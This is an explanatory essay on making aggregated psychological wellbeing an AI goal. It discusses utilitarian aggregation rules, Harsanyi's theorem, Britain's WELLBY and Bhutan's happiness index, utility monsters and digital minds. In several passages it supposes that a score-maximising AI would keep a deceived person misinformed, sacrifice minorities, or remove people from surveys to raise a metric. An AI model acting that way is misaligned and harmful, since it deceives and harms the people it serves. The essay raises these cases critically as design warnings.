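# Adding Up Psychological Wellbeing as a Goal for AI, and the Objections to Utilitarianism

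## What is proposed, and the three objections to it

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories on which the right action is the one that produces the most total wellbeing across everyone it affects. Jeremy Bentham made it famous in the eighteenth century, and philosophers and economists have argued over it ever since. A similar proposal in discussions of artificial intelligence is that designers should give an AI system the goal of human wellbeing, measured as psychologists do, with questionnaires about how people feel and how satisfied they are with their lives.

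Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024), in *Positive AI*, cite several supporters of making wellbeing a goal for AI. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called it the proper goal in 2018. Jan Leike, then a head of alignment research at OpenAI, spoke of "flourishing", and a growing number of scholars want to build wellbeing metrics into AI systems. Wellbeing is attractive as a goal because it covers much of what people worry about in AI and a large research literature already exists on measuring it. The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* defends a milder version, in which imperfect scales guide research and deployment but are not mistaken for wellbeing itself. The classic objections to utilitarianism apply to a stronger version, in which the system combines everyone's scores into one number and tries to maximize it.

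### Four choices

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, splits textbook utilitarianism into an account of individual wellbeing (pleasure), a rule for getting from individuals to the overall good (addition) and a principle about what to do (bring about the most good). The AI proposal has the same parts, plus one that is easy to miss while the population stays fixed. Its designers must choose:

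1. what to measure in each individual;
2. whom to count: users, all living people, future people, animals, perhaps digital minds;
3. how to combine the scores, which is the job of an aggregation rule, a formula that turns many people's scores into one number for ranking outcomes;
4. whether a machine should then maximise that number.

These choices are separate. Someone can accept life satisfaction as the measure but reject adding it up, or accept adding as a way to compare outcomes but refuse to let a machine maximise the total.

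Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that a common training method already builds in the fourth choice. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives numerical rewards and learns the behaviour that collects the most reward in the long run. Roff likens such an agent to a utilitarian who judges each act by the pleasure it produces. The likeness is only formal when the reward doesn't measure welfare, as in a chess program, but it becomes more than that once designers put pooled wellbeing scores into the reward. Human utilitarians can hold that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total and still follow ordinary rules, such as keeping promises, because they think the rules serve the total better than constant calculation would. A machine that maximises the total directly has no such rules unless somebody adds them.

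### What the psychological scales measure

Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to what is useful for getting it. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) sorts theories of wellbeing into three groups, following the philosopher Derek Parfit. Under hedonism, wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. Under desire theories, it is getting what one wants, even if that brings no pleasure. Under objective list theories, certain things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for a person whatever that person feels or wants.

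Each of these theories has problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* illustrates one for hedonism with a thought experiment. A soul in heaven can choose between eighty years of a rich human life and the life of an oyster, which has faint pleasures but can last as long as the soul likes. If only the amount of pleasure matters, the oyster's life must be better once it is long enough, but many people would refuse it at any length.

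Psychologists have mostly measured wellbeing without settling the dispute. The OECD's guidelines for national statistics offices (2025) divide subjective wellbeing into life evaluation, affect (feelings and moods) and eudaimonia (the sense that one's life is worthwhile and well lived). The most common measure is life satisfaction, a form of life evaluation in which people rate their life as a whole, usually from 0 to 10. By 2023, close to 90 per cent of OECD countries collected it in representative household surveys. Affect questions cover a short period, often the day before, and researchers can subtract the negative feelings from the positive ones to get a balance. Martin Seligman, a founder of positive psychology, instead divides wellbeing into five elements: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment (PERMA).

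These measures fit the philosophers' three families of theories only loosely. The balance of feelings is roughly hedonism in questionnaire form. PERMA resembles an objective list, except that in practice respondents report how good their own relationships are. Life satisfaction is harder to place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that researchers who rely on it are probably assuming some kind of hedonism, but a rating is a judgement, and someone in a miserable week can sincerely rate her life at 8. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* is more convincing in arguing that Parfit's scheme leaves out theories that define wellbeing as a person's satisfaction with, or endorsement of, their own life. Of the three families, life satisfaction comes nearest to the desire view, since the respondent judges whether her life is going as she wants.

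Psychological wellbeing is still not the same as getting what one wants. A woman might feel good and be highly satisfied with her life because she wrongly believes that her husband adores her. A desire theorist would say that she wanted to be loved and is not, and her answers to a questionnaire cannot reflect this loss. An AI that maximises her scores has no reason to tell her the truth.

A 0-to-10 survey scale is bounded, with a fixed top and bottom that are the same for everyone, whereas philosophers usually set no upper limit on wellbeing. They also allow it to be negative, as in a life of unrelieved agony that is worse for the person than no life at all. The survey scale has no negative numbers, so someone has to decide which score marks the neutral level, at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

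### Four aggregation rules

Suppose that n people have scores w₁, w₂, …, wₙ. Four rules dominate the discussion.

- Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum, w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ.
- Average utilitarianism ranks them by the sum divided by n.
- Prioritarianism ranks them by g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ), where g is a concave function: it always rises, but ever more slowly, so that a gain counts for more the worse off the person who receives it. The square root is a simple example.
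- Maximin, which the philosopher John Rawls made famous, ranks them by the smallest of the scores.

Here are three policies and the life satisfaction of three invented people under each.

| Policy | Lena | Omar | Ruth | Sum | Average | Sum of square roots | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 0 | **19** | **6.33** | 6.16 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 4 | 4 | 17 | 5.67 | **7.00** | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5.00 | 6.71 | **5** |

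The sum and the average both favour A, and with a fixed number of people they always rank the options the same way. Adding square roots favours B, because raising Ruth from 0 to 4 adds 2 to the total, while lowering Omar from 9 to 4 subtracts only 1. Maximin favours C, although in the move from B to C Lena loses four points and Omar and Ruth gain only one each. Sen points out in *Rawls versus Bentham* that maximin ignores the size of gains and losses, and that the sum ignores how well off the people who gain and lose are.

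If a fourth person with a score of 2 is added to policy A, the sum rises to 21 but the average falls to 5.25, so the two rules can disagree when the number of people changes. Whether the sum rises also depends on which score counts as neutral. If a neutral life scores 3 instead of 0, everyone's score drops by three, the newcomer counts as −1, and adding them lowers the total from 10 to 9.

All four rules require interpersonal comparisons, which are judgements that one person's wellbeing, or a change in it, is greater than another's. The sum requires a point to represent the same amount of wellbeing for Lena as for Ruth, while maximin requires only knowing who is worst off.

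### Harsanyi's argument for adding

Bentham told his readers to add up the pleasures and pains of everyone concerned, and Greaves remarks that one searches his work in vain for a reason to add and not combine them in some other way. The economist John Harsanyi supplied one. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved what has come to be known as the aggregation theorem. It concerns prospects, that is, outcomes with probabilities attached, for a fixed group of people, and it has three premises:

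- What is better or worse for each person follows expected utility theory: one can give outcomes numbers, called utilities, so that the better prospect is always the one with the higher probability-weighted average.
- What is better or worse overall follows the same theory.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (Economists call this the ex ante Pareto principle.)

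These imply that the overall ranking is a sum of individual utilities. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) derives this with almost no mathematics. Each person's utilities run from 0, the worst result in the case at hand, to 1, the best. A holiday has utility 0.7 for Lena if it is exactly as good for her as a 70 per cent chance of the best result and a 30 per cent chance of the worst. The overall ranking has its own scale, with 0 where both Lena and Omar get their worst result and 1 where both get their best. The derivation then solves for x, the overall value of an outcome that has utility a for Lena and utility b for Omar.

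In the joint toss, heads gives both Lena and Omar their good things and tails gives both the worst. In the split toss, heads gives Lena her good thing and Omar the worst, and tails does the reverse. Each person has an even chance of their good thing in either toss, so the tosses are equally good for each of them and, by the third premise, equally good overall. The joint toss is worth half of x. The split toss is worth half the value of Lena's good thing alone plus half the value of Omar's alone. While Omar stays at his worst, the overall ranking must follow Lena's, so her good thing alone is worth a times a constant u, the overall value of her getting the best and him the worst. By the same reasoning, his alone is worth b times a constant v. Since the two tosses have equal value, x = ua + vb.

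Maximin fails at the first step. It favours the joint toss because that toss gives the worse-off person some chance of doing well, even though neither Lena nor Omar has a reason to prefer one toss to the other. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* concludes that if an AI must merge many people's preferences into one goal, any alternative to adding can lead it to a choice that is bad for everyone in the population.

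Suppose, for example, that a machine ranks outcomes by the sum of the square roots of people's scores, and that Omar and Ruth each care only about their own expected score. The machine can give both of them 4 for certain, or toss a coin that gives one of them 10 and the other 0. The toss is better for both, since each has an expected score of 5. But the machine picks the certain 4s, because √4 + √4 = 4, while √10 + √0 is about 3.16. This looks like a mistake, though an egalitarian will reply that the machine chose correctly, because the toss leaves someone with 0. Greaves notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the third premise.

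Amartya Sen's reply challenges the theorem's conclusion rather than its premises. The theorem sums utilities, which are numbers that describe how prospects rank, and nothing in the proof makes them amounts of wellbeing. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, treats this as a problem of measurement. On the critics' view, expected utility theory yields only an ordering, while utilitarianism needs differences whose size is meaningful. Suppose that everyone's utility is the square root of their wellbeing. All three premises can still hold, but the theorem then adds up square roots of wellbeing, which is a form of prioritarianism and would favour B in the table. Harsanyi was not persuaded, and accused Sen of acting as a utilitarian while refusing the name, a "cumbersome camouflage operation".

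To get from the theorem to the plain sum one needs a further claim, which philosophers call Bernoulli's Hypothesis: one prospect is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected wellbeing is at least as high. A life at 5 for certain would then be exactly as good as an even chance of 10 or 0. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk concede that this looks implausible at first, though they sketch an indirect defence. (One also needs impartiality between persons, to make the weights u and v equal.)

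Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, arguing that before decision theory the word "wellbeing" did not pick out an exact quantity. People could say which of two lives went better, but "twice as much better" had no settled meaning, so Harsanyi was free to define it using gambles. This is a good defence of adding up wellbeing in Bentham's sense, but it helps the psychological proposal much less, because there the quantity is already defined as the number the respondent ticks, without reference to gambles. To justify adding life satisfaction points with Harsanyi's theorem, one would have to show that a guaranteed 5 is as good for a person as a coin toss between 10 and 0, and probably few people would take the toss. The theorem is still a strong argument against maximin, but whether it supports maximising the sum of the scores or the sum of a concave function of them depends on the right attitude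 to risk.

### The three objections

Sen's objection concerns what Harsanyi proved. Mongin and Pivato (2018) rightly separate it from the ethical objections to utilitarianism itself, three of which have become classics.

Robert Nozick's utility monster is an imagined being that gains far more wellbeing from any resource than others lose by giving it up. If the goal is to maximize total wellbeing, everyone else's resources should go to the monster. The objection is to adding up wellbeing, and it also depends on how wellbeing is measured, because the monster's wellbeing must be able to keep rising.

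The Repugnant Conclusion is Parfit's name for the claim that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. Total utilitarianism implies this claim because enough small positive numbers add up to more than any fixed total. The objection is to adding up wellbeing while also counting people who will exist only if the decision goes a certain way.

The sacrifice of minorities can arise among ordinary people who already exist, because enough small benefits to the many can outweigh a terrible loss to a few. In policy A, for example, Lena and Omar prosper while Ruth is at the bottom of the scale. The objection is to the aggregation rule, which lets one person's gain cancel another's loss, and also to maximisation, because a pure maximiser treats no act against Ruth as forbidden.

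## Two governments that add up wellbeing: Britain's WELLBY and Bhutan's happiness index

British officials already use a calculation much like the one that favoured policy A. Their unit, the WELLBY (wellbeing-adjusted life year), is one point of life satisfaction on a 0-to-10 scale for one person for one year. Economists at the London School of Economics developed it, and HM Treasury, the finance ministry, adopted it in its *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021). An analyst estimates how much a policy will change people's life satisfaction, multiplies by the number of people and years, and converts the result into money at £13,000 per WELLBY so that it can be compared with the policy's costs.

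Losing a job, for example, lowers life satisfaction by about 0.46 points, beyond the effect of the lost income. At £13,000 a point, that is a loss of £5,980 for each year out of work. Going from "occasionally" lonely to "hardly ever" lonely adds about 0.7 points, which is worth £9,100 a year.

### Where the £13,000 comes from

The figure is the midpoint of two estimates, rounded to £10,000 and £16,000. The lower one is based on the value that British government appraisals already gave to a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health. That value was £70,158 in 2019 prices. People without health problems rate their lives at about 8 on average, and the Treasury assumed that a state as bad as being dead corresponds to a 1. A QALY therefore corresponds to seven points, and one point is worth £70,158 / 7 = £10,023. The 1 is the least certain of these numbers. A small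 British survey had put it at around 2, which would raise the value of a WELLBY to about £11,700.

The higher estimate comes from income. Life satisfaction rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds the same number of points. The economist Daniel Fujiwara's estimate of this link implies that 1 per cent more income adds about 0.0196 points on the 0-to-10 scale. For someone on average earnings of £30,673, 1 per cent is about £307. At that rate, a whole point costs £30,673 / 1.96 = £15,649. The rate holds only for small changes, because each extra pound adds less satisfaction. By the same formula, a single person on those earnings would need a raise of about £20,400 to gain the full point.

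Taken literally, the income method values a point of satisfaction more highly for richer people. A point would be worth about £7,650 to someone earning £15,000 and £30,600 to someone earning £60,000. For reasons of equity, HM Treasury uses the same value for everyone, as it does for health. If an AI had wellbeing as part of its goal and inferred the value of wellbeing from what people pay, it would give the rich more weight without anyone having decided that it should.

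The £13,000 is still the official value. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, the government's current rules for judging public spending, refers officials to the wellbeing guidance for the latest figure. In June 2026 an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update that guidance. She cited the 2021 text and announced no revision, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026). The figure is in 2019 prices, and analysts raise it in line with inflation and growth in national income per head.

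They also discount future wellbeing, at 1.5 per cent a year for the first thirty years, so a point of life satisfaction thirty years from now counts for about 0.64 of a point today. Many utilitarians would accept a discount only for the risk that the benefit never arrives, because they think it makes no difference when a person's wellbeing occurs.

### Sixty WELLBYs, two ways

Suppose one programme raises the life satisfaction of 100 people by 0.3 points for two years. It produces 100 × 0.3 × 2 = 60 WELLBYs. A second programme raises the life satisfaction of six people by 5 points for two years, which also produces 6 × 5 × 2 = 60 WELLBYs. Leaving discounting aside, each programme is worth £780,000.

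The WELLBY count doesn't depend on how satisfied people were to begin with. If the hundred were already content and go from 7.5 to 7.8, while the six were miserable and go from 2 to 7, each group gains 30 WELLBYs a year. A prioritarian who adds up the square roots of the scores gets a yearly gain of 7.4 from helping the six and 5.4 from helping the hundred, and so prefers to help the six.

It can also favour harming people. If the only way to give the hundred their 0.3 points is to take 5 points from five other people for the same two years, the gain is 60 WELLBYs and the loss is 50. At the official value of a WELLBY, the policy has a net benefit of £130,000. Such a policy sacrifices a minority, and the bounded scale does little to prevent this, because it limits each person's loss to ten points a year but not the number of people who can each gain a little.

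In practice, the calculation seldom includes small gains. HM Treasury warns analysts against trusting estimates of how minor changes, such as a few more trips to the cinema, affect life satisfaction. This rule is about evidence, not fairness, so a tiny benefit would count in full if it were measured well. An AI system with data on millions of people might measure tiny benefits very well.

### What the Treasury does about distribution

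On inequality, the wellbeing guidance refers analysts to the Green Book rather than adding its own rule, and advises them to look beyond averages and find out who will be worst affected. The Green Book has a formula for weighting gains and losses, but the weights depend on income. A group's weight is the ratio of the national median income to the group's median income, raised to the power of 1.3. A group with half the national median income has a weight of 2^1.3, or about 2.5. Officials must show the weighted result next to the unweighted one.

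This weighting is itself utilitarian. It corrects for the fact that £1,000 adds more wellbeing to a poor household than to a rich one, so a figure already in points of wellbeing doesn't need it. In one of HM Treasury's worked examples, a youth programme helps some participants into jobs. The analyst multiplies the extra income of £10,456 by 2.4, because the participants are poor, and then adds £5,980, unweighted, for the wellbeing effect of having a job. The formula does not give extra weight to people with low life satisfaction, which would be prioritarian.

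The same thing happens when a policy is meant to reduce inequality. The OECD's *The WELLBY Well‑being Valuation Method in the United Kingdom* cites a 2022 government strategy for poorer regions, which estimated that raising the bottom quarter of places to average life satisfaction would be worth between £57 billion and £92 billion. At the official range of prices per WELLBY, that is about 5.7 million WELLBYs. The same number gained in the happiest quarter of places would have been worth just as much.

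The six miserable people have some protection because officials do not have to maximise the WELLBY total. HM Treasury tells officials not to choose a project on its ratio of benefits to costs alone, and to weigh the distribution of benefits, the risks and whatever they could not price before reaching a "balanced judgement". They also have legal duties towards groups such as disabled people. In terms of the four choices, Britain has settled what to measure and how to add it, but has chosen not to base decisions on the total alone. An AI system with the WELLBY total as its goal would have no officials to weigh these other considerations.

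### Whether the scores can be added

All this arithmetic assumes that a step from 3 to 4 adds as much wellbeing as a step from 7 to 8, and that a one-point step is worth the same to everybody. HM Treasury states both assumptions openly.

In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang (2019) challenge the assumption that every step on the scale is an equal gain in wellbeing. Someone who moves from 7 to 8 tells us that her life has got better but not by how much, so any renumbering of the answers that keeps them in order fits the data equally well. Suppose two hamlets have two inhabitants each. In the first, both answer 5, and in the second, one answers 2 and the other 9. The second hamlet has the higher average, 5.5 against 5. But if a person's wellbeing is the square root of their answer, the first hamlet has the higher average, 2.24 against 2.21. This is a practical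 version of Sen's objection to Harsanyi's utilities.

Economists often assume that the answers reflect a continuous quantity of happiness, h, which follows a bell curve in each group. Bond and Lang show that this doesn't solve the problem. Suppose h has mean μ and standard deviation σ. For any positive c, e^(ch) ranks people in the same order as h, but its mean is e^(cμ + c²σ²/2). When c is large enough, the group with the larger σ has the higher mean, even if its μ is lower. The transformation −e^(−ch) also keeps people in the same order, but when c is large enough, it gives the group with the larger σ the lower mean. So unless the two groups have exactly the same σ, one of these transformations can reverse their ranking. Bond and Lang reversed the standard findings in all nine prominent areas of happiness research they examined, using transformations they consider plausible.

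One way around this problem is to compare medians, since the middle person stays in the middle however the answers are renumbered. But this doesn't help someone who wants a sum, because the median stays the same when the people at the bottom become even worse off.

The mathematics is sound, but it shows only that the steps could be very unequal, and we need data to tell whether they are. In *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings*, Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald (2022) used about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed people in Germany, Britain and Australia over four decades. A single number for how someone felt predicted their later actions better than a whole set of economic and social facts about them. The lower people rated their job, partner or neighbourhood, the more likely they were to leave it, and the relationship was close to a straight line. We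 would expect a curve if the gap between 3 and 4 were several times the gap between 7 and 8.

This is good evidence that the numbers carry information and some evidence that the steps between them are roughly even. It doesn't settle whether the steps are even, because nobody has measured how feelings lead people to leave. If that relationship and the one between feelings and reported numbers are both curved, the two curves could cancel out. Leaving also depends on having somewhere to go.

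*Happy Times* (Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer, 2023) uses the time people take to answer to recover some of the missing information. Someone who is clearly happy answers quickly, while someone on the border between two answers hesitates, so response times are a clue to where people stand within each answer. In an online experiment, Liu and Netzer could reject the usual statistical assumptions in some cases, but their evidence mostly supported the qualitative conclusions of the standard methods. That is enough to support many claims about which group is happier, but not enough for the WELLBY, which also depends on the size of the differences.

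The other assumption, that a point is worth the same to everybody, is harder to defend. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper, Heffetz and colleagues (2023) asked about 3,350 American online workers to rate their wellbeing and to answer calibration questions designed to have the same objective answer for everyone, so any differences in the calibration answers must come from how people use the scale. These differences were substantial and correlated with demographic characteristics. Correcting for them changed the results in some standard applications but not others.

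How much this damages the WELLBY depends on the kind of difference. If Lena always answers one point higher than Omar would in the same condition, the extra point cancels out when an analyst compares her answers before and after a policy. But if Lena spreads her answers across the whole scale and Omar keeps his between 4 and 7, the same improvement might raise her answer by 2 points and his by 1, and her gain would then count twice as much in the sum. Such habits tend to average out in a large random sample, but not when the people who gain from a policy use the scale differently from the people who lose. The link with demographics suggests that this will sometimes happen.

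The scores are therefore fairly trustworthy for what survey researchers mostly use them for, which is finding out whether something makes large groups of people more satisfied. Trading 5 points for each of six people against 0.3 points for each of a hundred requires much stronger assumptions. The steps must be even over half the length of the scale, and a point must mean the same to the six as to the hundred. An AI maximiser would make such trades constantly, with nobody to notice when the answer looked absurd.

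### Bhutan's index, which counts who has enough

Bhutan, a Himalayan kingdom of fewer than 800,000 people, does not add up life satisfaction. Its fourth king coined the phrase "Gross National Happiness" in the 1970s, and researchers later turned it into an index. Ura, Alkire, Zangmo and colleagues (2012) describe the method in *A Short Guide to Gross National Happiness Index*. A national survey covers nine domains:

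- psychological wellbeing
- health
- education
- time use
- cultural diversity and resilience
- good governance
- community vitality
- ecological diversity and resilience
- living standards

The index gives its nine domains equal weight and divides each domain's weight among its indicators. There are 33 indicators in total, and each has a sufficiency cut-off, a level that counts as enough. The cut-off for schooling is six years. The cut-off for life satisfaction is 19 on a scale from 5 to 25, which is the total from five survey questions. Life satisfaction has a third of its domain's weight, or only about 4 per cent of the whole index. The index is closer to an objective list than to a questionnaire about feelings.

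A person who reaches the cut-off in at least 66 per cent of the weighted indicators counts as happy. The index is then

GNH = 1 − H × A,

where H is the share of people who are not yet happy and A is the average share of the weighted indicators in which those people fall short. The index stood at 0.743 in 2010 and 0.756 in 2015, and the 2022 survey put it at 0.781. In that survey 48.1 per cent of people counted as happy, so H was 0.519, and the score implies that the rest fell short in about 42 per cent of the indicators.

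Suppose that Lena has enough in 90 per cent of the indicators, Omar in 60 and Ruth in 30. Only Lena counts as happy, so H is 2/3. Omar and Ruth fall short in 40 and 70 per cent of the indicators, so A is 0.55. The index is 1 − 2/3 × 0.55 = 0.63. Giving Lena 1, Omar 0.6 and Ruth 0.3 and taking the average produces the same result.

No further improvement in Lena's life can raise this number. If her income is already above the cut-off, more income adds nothing, and because she already counts as happy, reaching sufficiency in the last tenth of the indicators adds nothing either. Each person can contribute at most 1 before averaging, however much they enjoy what they are given, so there is little point in concentrating resources on one person. The index also doesn't grow with the population. If Bhutan had twice as many people with the same spread of lives, its score would still be 0.781, and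 no number of additional people with poor lives would raise it. The sum of life satisfaction, by contrast, rises with every extra person who scores above the neutral level.

Cut-offs also avoid most of Bond and Lang's objection. Whether Ruth's answer is above or below 19 depends only on the order of the points, not on how far apart they are. Differences in how people use the scale are still a problem, because someone who habitually gives low answers can fall below the cut-off when a neighbour in the same condition does not.

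Maximising the index could still mean sacrificing minorities, however. Suppose the government can help either Omar or Ruth reach sufficiency in another 10 per cent of the indicators. Helping Ruth takes her from 0.3 to 0.4 and raises the index from 0.63 to 0.67. Helping Omar takes him from 60 per cent to 70, past the 66 per cent threshold, so he counts as 1 instead of 0.6 and the index rises to 0.77. The same help raises the index four times as much when it goes to the person who needs it less. A machine that maximised the index would help people just under the threshold first and the worst off last. It could also deprive Lena of sufficiency in more than a quarter of the indicators in which she now has enough, without lowering the index, as long as she did not fall below 66 per cent.

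A sufficiency index also gives great power to whoever sets the cut-offs. The cut-off of six years of schooling is modest and uncontroversial, but one culture indicator concerns Driglam Namzha, Bhutan's official code of etiquette and dress. People from a minority with other customs may fall short on it without being any worse off.

### People outside the survey

Bhutan has such a minority, and its history shows a problem that no aggregation rule can solve. Nepali-speaking people, known as Lhotshampas, had lived in the south for generations. A 1985 law tightened the conditions for citizenship, and during a 1988 census of the south, officials demanded proof of residence from 1958, such as a tax receipt. They classed many who could not produce it as illegal immigrants. In 1989 the government made the dress code compulsory for everyone, including Nepali speakers. Protests followed in 1990, then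 arrests and violence, and in the early 1990s tens of thousands of people fled or were driven over the border. In *Last Hope*, Human Rights Watch (2007) put the number of refugees in camps in Nepal at more than 100,000, a very large number relative to Bhutan's small population. Bhutan's government maintained that many of them had been illegal immigrants or had left voluntarily.

The index did not cause any of this, since it did not yet exist. When surveyors began collecting its data more than a decade later, they interviewed people who lived in Bhutan. The sample could include Lhotshampas who had stayed, but not those in the camps or those who had since resettled abroad, most of them in the United States. Any harm the expulsion did to the people outside Bhutan has therefore never lowered the country's score.

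An average can even rise when a country expels people. If eight people in a country of ten count as 1 and the other two as 0.3, the index is 0.86. If the country expels those two, the index rises to 1, a perfect score. A total is less likely to reward expulsion, because it falls when people with positive scores are driven out. But neither measure counts how those people fare afterwards.

Britain's figures have smaller gaps of the same kind. HM Treasury defines social value as value to residents of the United Kingdom, so harm to people abroad is not counted. Much of the life satisfaction data comes from a national survey of more than 300,000 adults a year. The survey leaves out people in care homes and prisons, as HM Treasury notes, and many of them probably have low life satisfaction. It also excludes children under 16.

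Journalists, courts and other countries can point out these flaws in a government's statistics. A machine that maximises the score could exploit them, because removing someone from the surveyed population can be easier than improving their life. Its designers would have to settle the list of people who count before the system acts, and keep on it everyone its actions might remove from the survey.

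## The utility monster, and AI systems that might become one

Deciding whose wellbeing counts includes deciding whether to count anything other than human beings. Adding a single being could change the total drastically if it were Nozick's utility monster, which gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Nozick introduced the monster in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* in 1974, where he wrote that utilitarianism seems to require that we "all be sacrificed in the monster's maw". He thought this plainly unacceptable and counted it against the theory.

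Suppose there are 100 apples, ten people and one monster. Each apple adds 1 unit of wellbeing if a person gets it and 100 if the monster does, no matter how many they have already had. If the people share the apples, the total is 100 units. If the monster gets them all, the total is 10,000, so a total utilitarian gives the people nothing. An average utilitarian does the same, since the number of beings is fixed. A prioritarian who adds up the square roots of each being's wellbeing gives the monster about 91 apples and each person a little less than one. Only maximin gives the monster less than it gives each person. The monster gets about a tenth of an apple, and everyone ends up with about 10 units of wellbeing.

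### Replies to Nozick

Derek Parfit doubted that we can imagine a utility monster. Its life would have to be millions of times as worth living as the best-off human's, and most people probably picture a glutton instead. If so, our disgust is poor evidence about a real utility monster. But Parfit also saw that a vast population can have more total wellbeing than we do, even if each life in it is barely good (the Repugnant Conclusion), so no single life needs to be that intense.

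Another reply is that we already accept this reasoning when we are the ones who gain. Most people would let a great many ants die to save a child, and a natural explanation is that the child's life holds far more wellbeing. A being whose capacity for wellbeing exceeded ours by as much as ours exceeds an ant's could use the same argument to justify sacrificing us. Anyone who rejects the monster therefore needs some other reason for ranking humans so far above insects. Nozick had already noticed the parallel with animals, but he counted it against utilitarianism, because if people always gain more from sacrificing an animal than the animal loses, a utilitarian rule makes animals too subordinate to people.

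The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell imagines a negative utility monster that starts out in immense suffering. Each resource it receives relieves far more suffering than humans would feel by giving it up. Many people think we should help this monster, even if we have to give up a great deal. The arithmetic is the same as in Nozick's case, so the arithmetic alone cannot be what we object to in Nozick's monster. A prioritarian can explain the difference, because the suffering monster is worse off than anyone, while Nozick's monster soon becomes the best off. Chappell's case is a good argument for letting one being's agony outweigh a lot of human comfort, but a much weaker one for giving up our lives to make a happy being happier.

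### What a bounded scale changes

A 0-to-10 scale rules out Nozick's monster, whose wellbeing has to be able to keep rising. If every score in the apple case is capped at 10, the monster reaches the cap after a tenth of an apple and gains nothing from any more. The total is then highest when the other 99.9 apples go to the people, who score 9.99 each. This is almost exactly the division that maximin gave without the cap. Bill Hibbard's utility function for an AI has the same kind of protection because it is built from human ratings between 0 and 1.

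The cap arbitrarily makes the monster's best life count for no more than anyone else's, whatever the monster feels. Survey respondents decide for themselves what a 10 means, which is no less arbitrary. If the monster reserves its 10 for a life with 1,000 apples, each apple adds only 0.01 points to its score, even though one apple gives the monster as much wellbeing as a hundred apples give a person.

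In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) discuss rules that give every agent's preferences equal weight. Such rules mostly rule out utility monsters with superhumanly strong preferences, but a digital thermostat might get the same weight as a complex mind. They also ignore the emotional signs we normally use to judge how badly somebody wants something. And powerful agents with good alternatives get no more weight than anyone else, so they may see no reason to cooperate.

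Because the scale has a bottom as well as a top, a being like Chappell's monster, in agony a thousand times worse than any human's, would score 0, the same as a person who is merely very dissatisfied with life. An AI that maximised the sum of the scores would then have no special reason to help it. Limiting the scale therefore gives the wrong answer in Chappell's case, though it gives the answer most people want in Nozick's.

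The other weakness of a cap is that it limits each individual but not the number of individuals. If the monster can copy itself freely, a thousand copies can eat a tenth of an apple each and score 10 each. Together they use up all 100 apples and score 10,000, the same as the single monster without a cap, and the people again get nothing. Using the average instead of the total gives no reward for making copies, but the average, like Bhutan's index, can rise when people are removed.

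### Digital minds as super-beneficiaries

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that software could become the kind of utility monster Nozick imagined. Because "monster" is an insult, they use the term "super-beneficiaries" for beings that turn resources into wellbeing far more efficiently than humans do. They assume that an AI of the right design could be conscious, and describe nine ways it might surpass humans.

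Some of the ways digital minds could gain more wellbeing than humans have nothing to do with intense feelings. Anyone with the hardware can copy a digital mind in moments, and the copies need no housing, transport or medicine. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month keeps ten digital minds running for a year, which gives 120 months of digital life for one month of human life. Digital minds could also think thousands of times faster than we do, so anyone using the WELLBY has to decide whether to count calendar years or years as the mind experiences them. Shulman and Bostrom think experienced time is the right measure. In that case, a mind that runs 1,000 times faster than a human and rates its life at 8 produces 8,000 WELLBYs in a calendar year, while a human can produce at most 10. So a bounded scale doesn't limit even a single individual's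 contribution to the total.

Other ways an AI could become a utility monster depend on what wellbeing is. If it is pleasure, engineers could leave out the boredom and tolerance that weaken human pleasures. They might also create pleasures stronger than any we know. Evolution had more reason to produce intense pain than intense pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from having any more offspring, while no single meal can increase its number of offspring nearly as much. On the desire view, wellbeing is getting what one wants, which is even easier to arrange. A mind whose only wish is that there be at least fourteen stars already has everything it wants, and it could truthfully rate its life at 10.

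The size of a mind also affects how much wellbeing a given amount of resources can produce. If wellbeing grows more slowly with size than the resources a mind needs, the most efficient choice is to build vast numbers of tiny minds. If it grows faster, a few giant minds are better. Human-sized minds would be best only if wellbeing per unit of resources happened to peak at our size, which would be a suspicious coincidence. Any single route might fail, but the argument needs only one of the nine to work, and once a digital mind exists, it could be copied like any other software.

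The problem remains even if we reject utilitarianism. Suppose a state pays everyone a basic income because AI has taken their jobs, and digital minds have an equal claim to it. If every mind gets the same payment, rapid copying drives the payment below what a human needs to live. If the state instead tries to give everyone equal benefits, the money goes to whoever lives most cheaply, since the amount that buys a human a day of life buys a digital mind a year. With equal votes, the digital majority would control the state. Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing any special rule for digital minds by asking whether we would accept it for humans. If people could make a baby every few minutes by putting garden waste into a machine, governments would surely limit births, so limits on copying needn't be unfair to digital minds.

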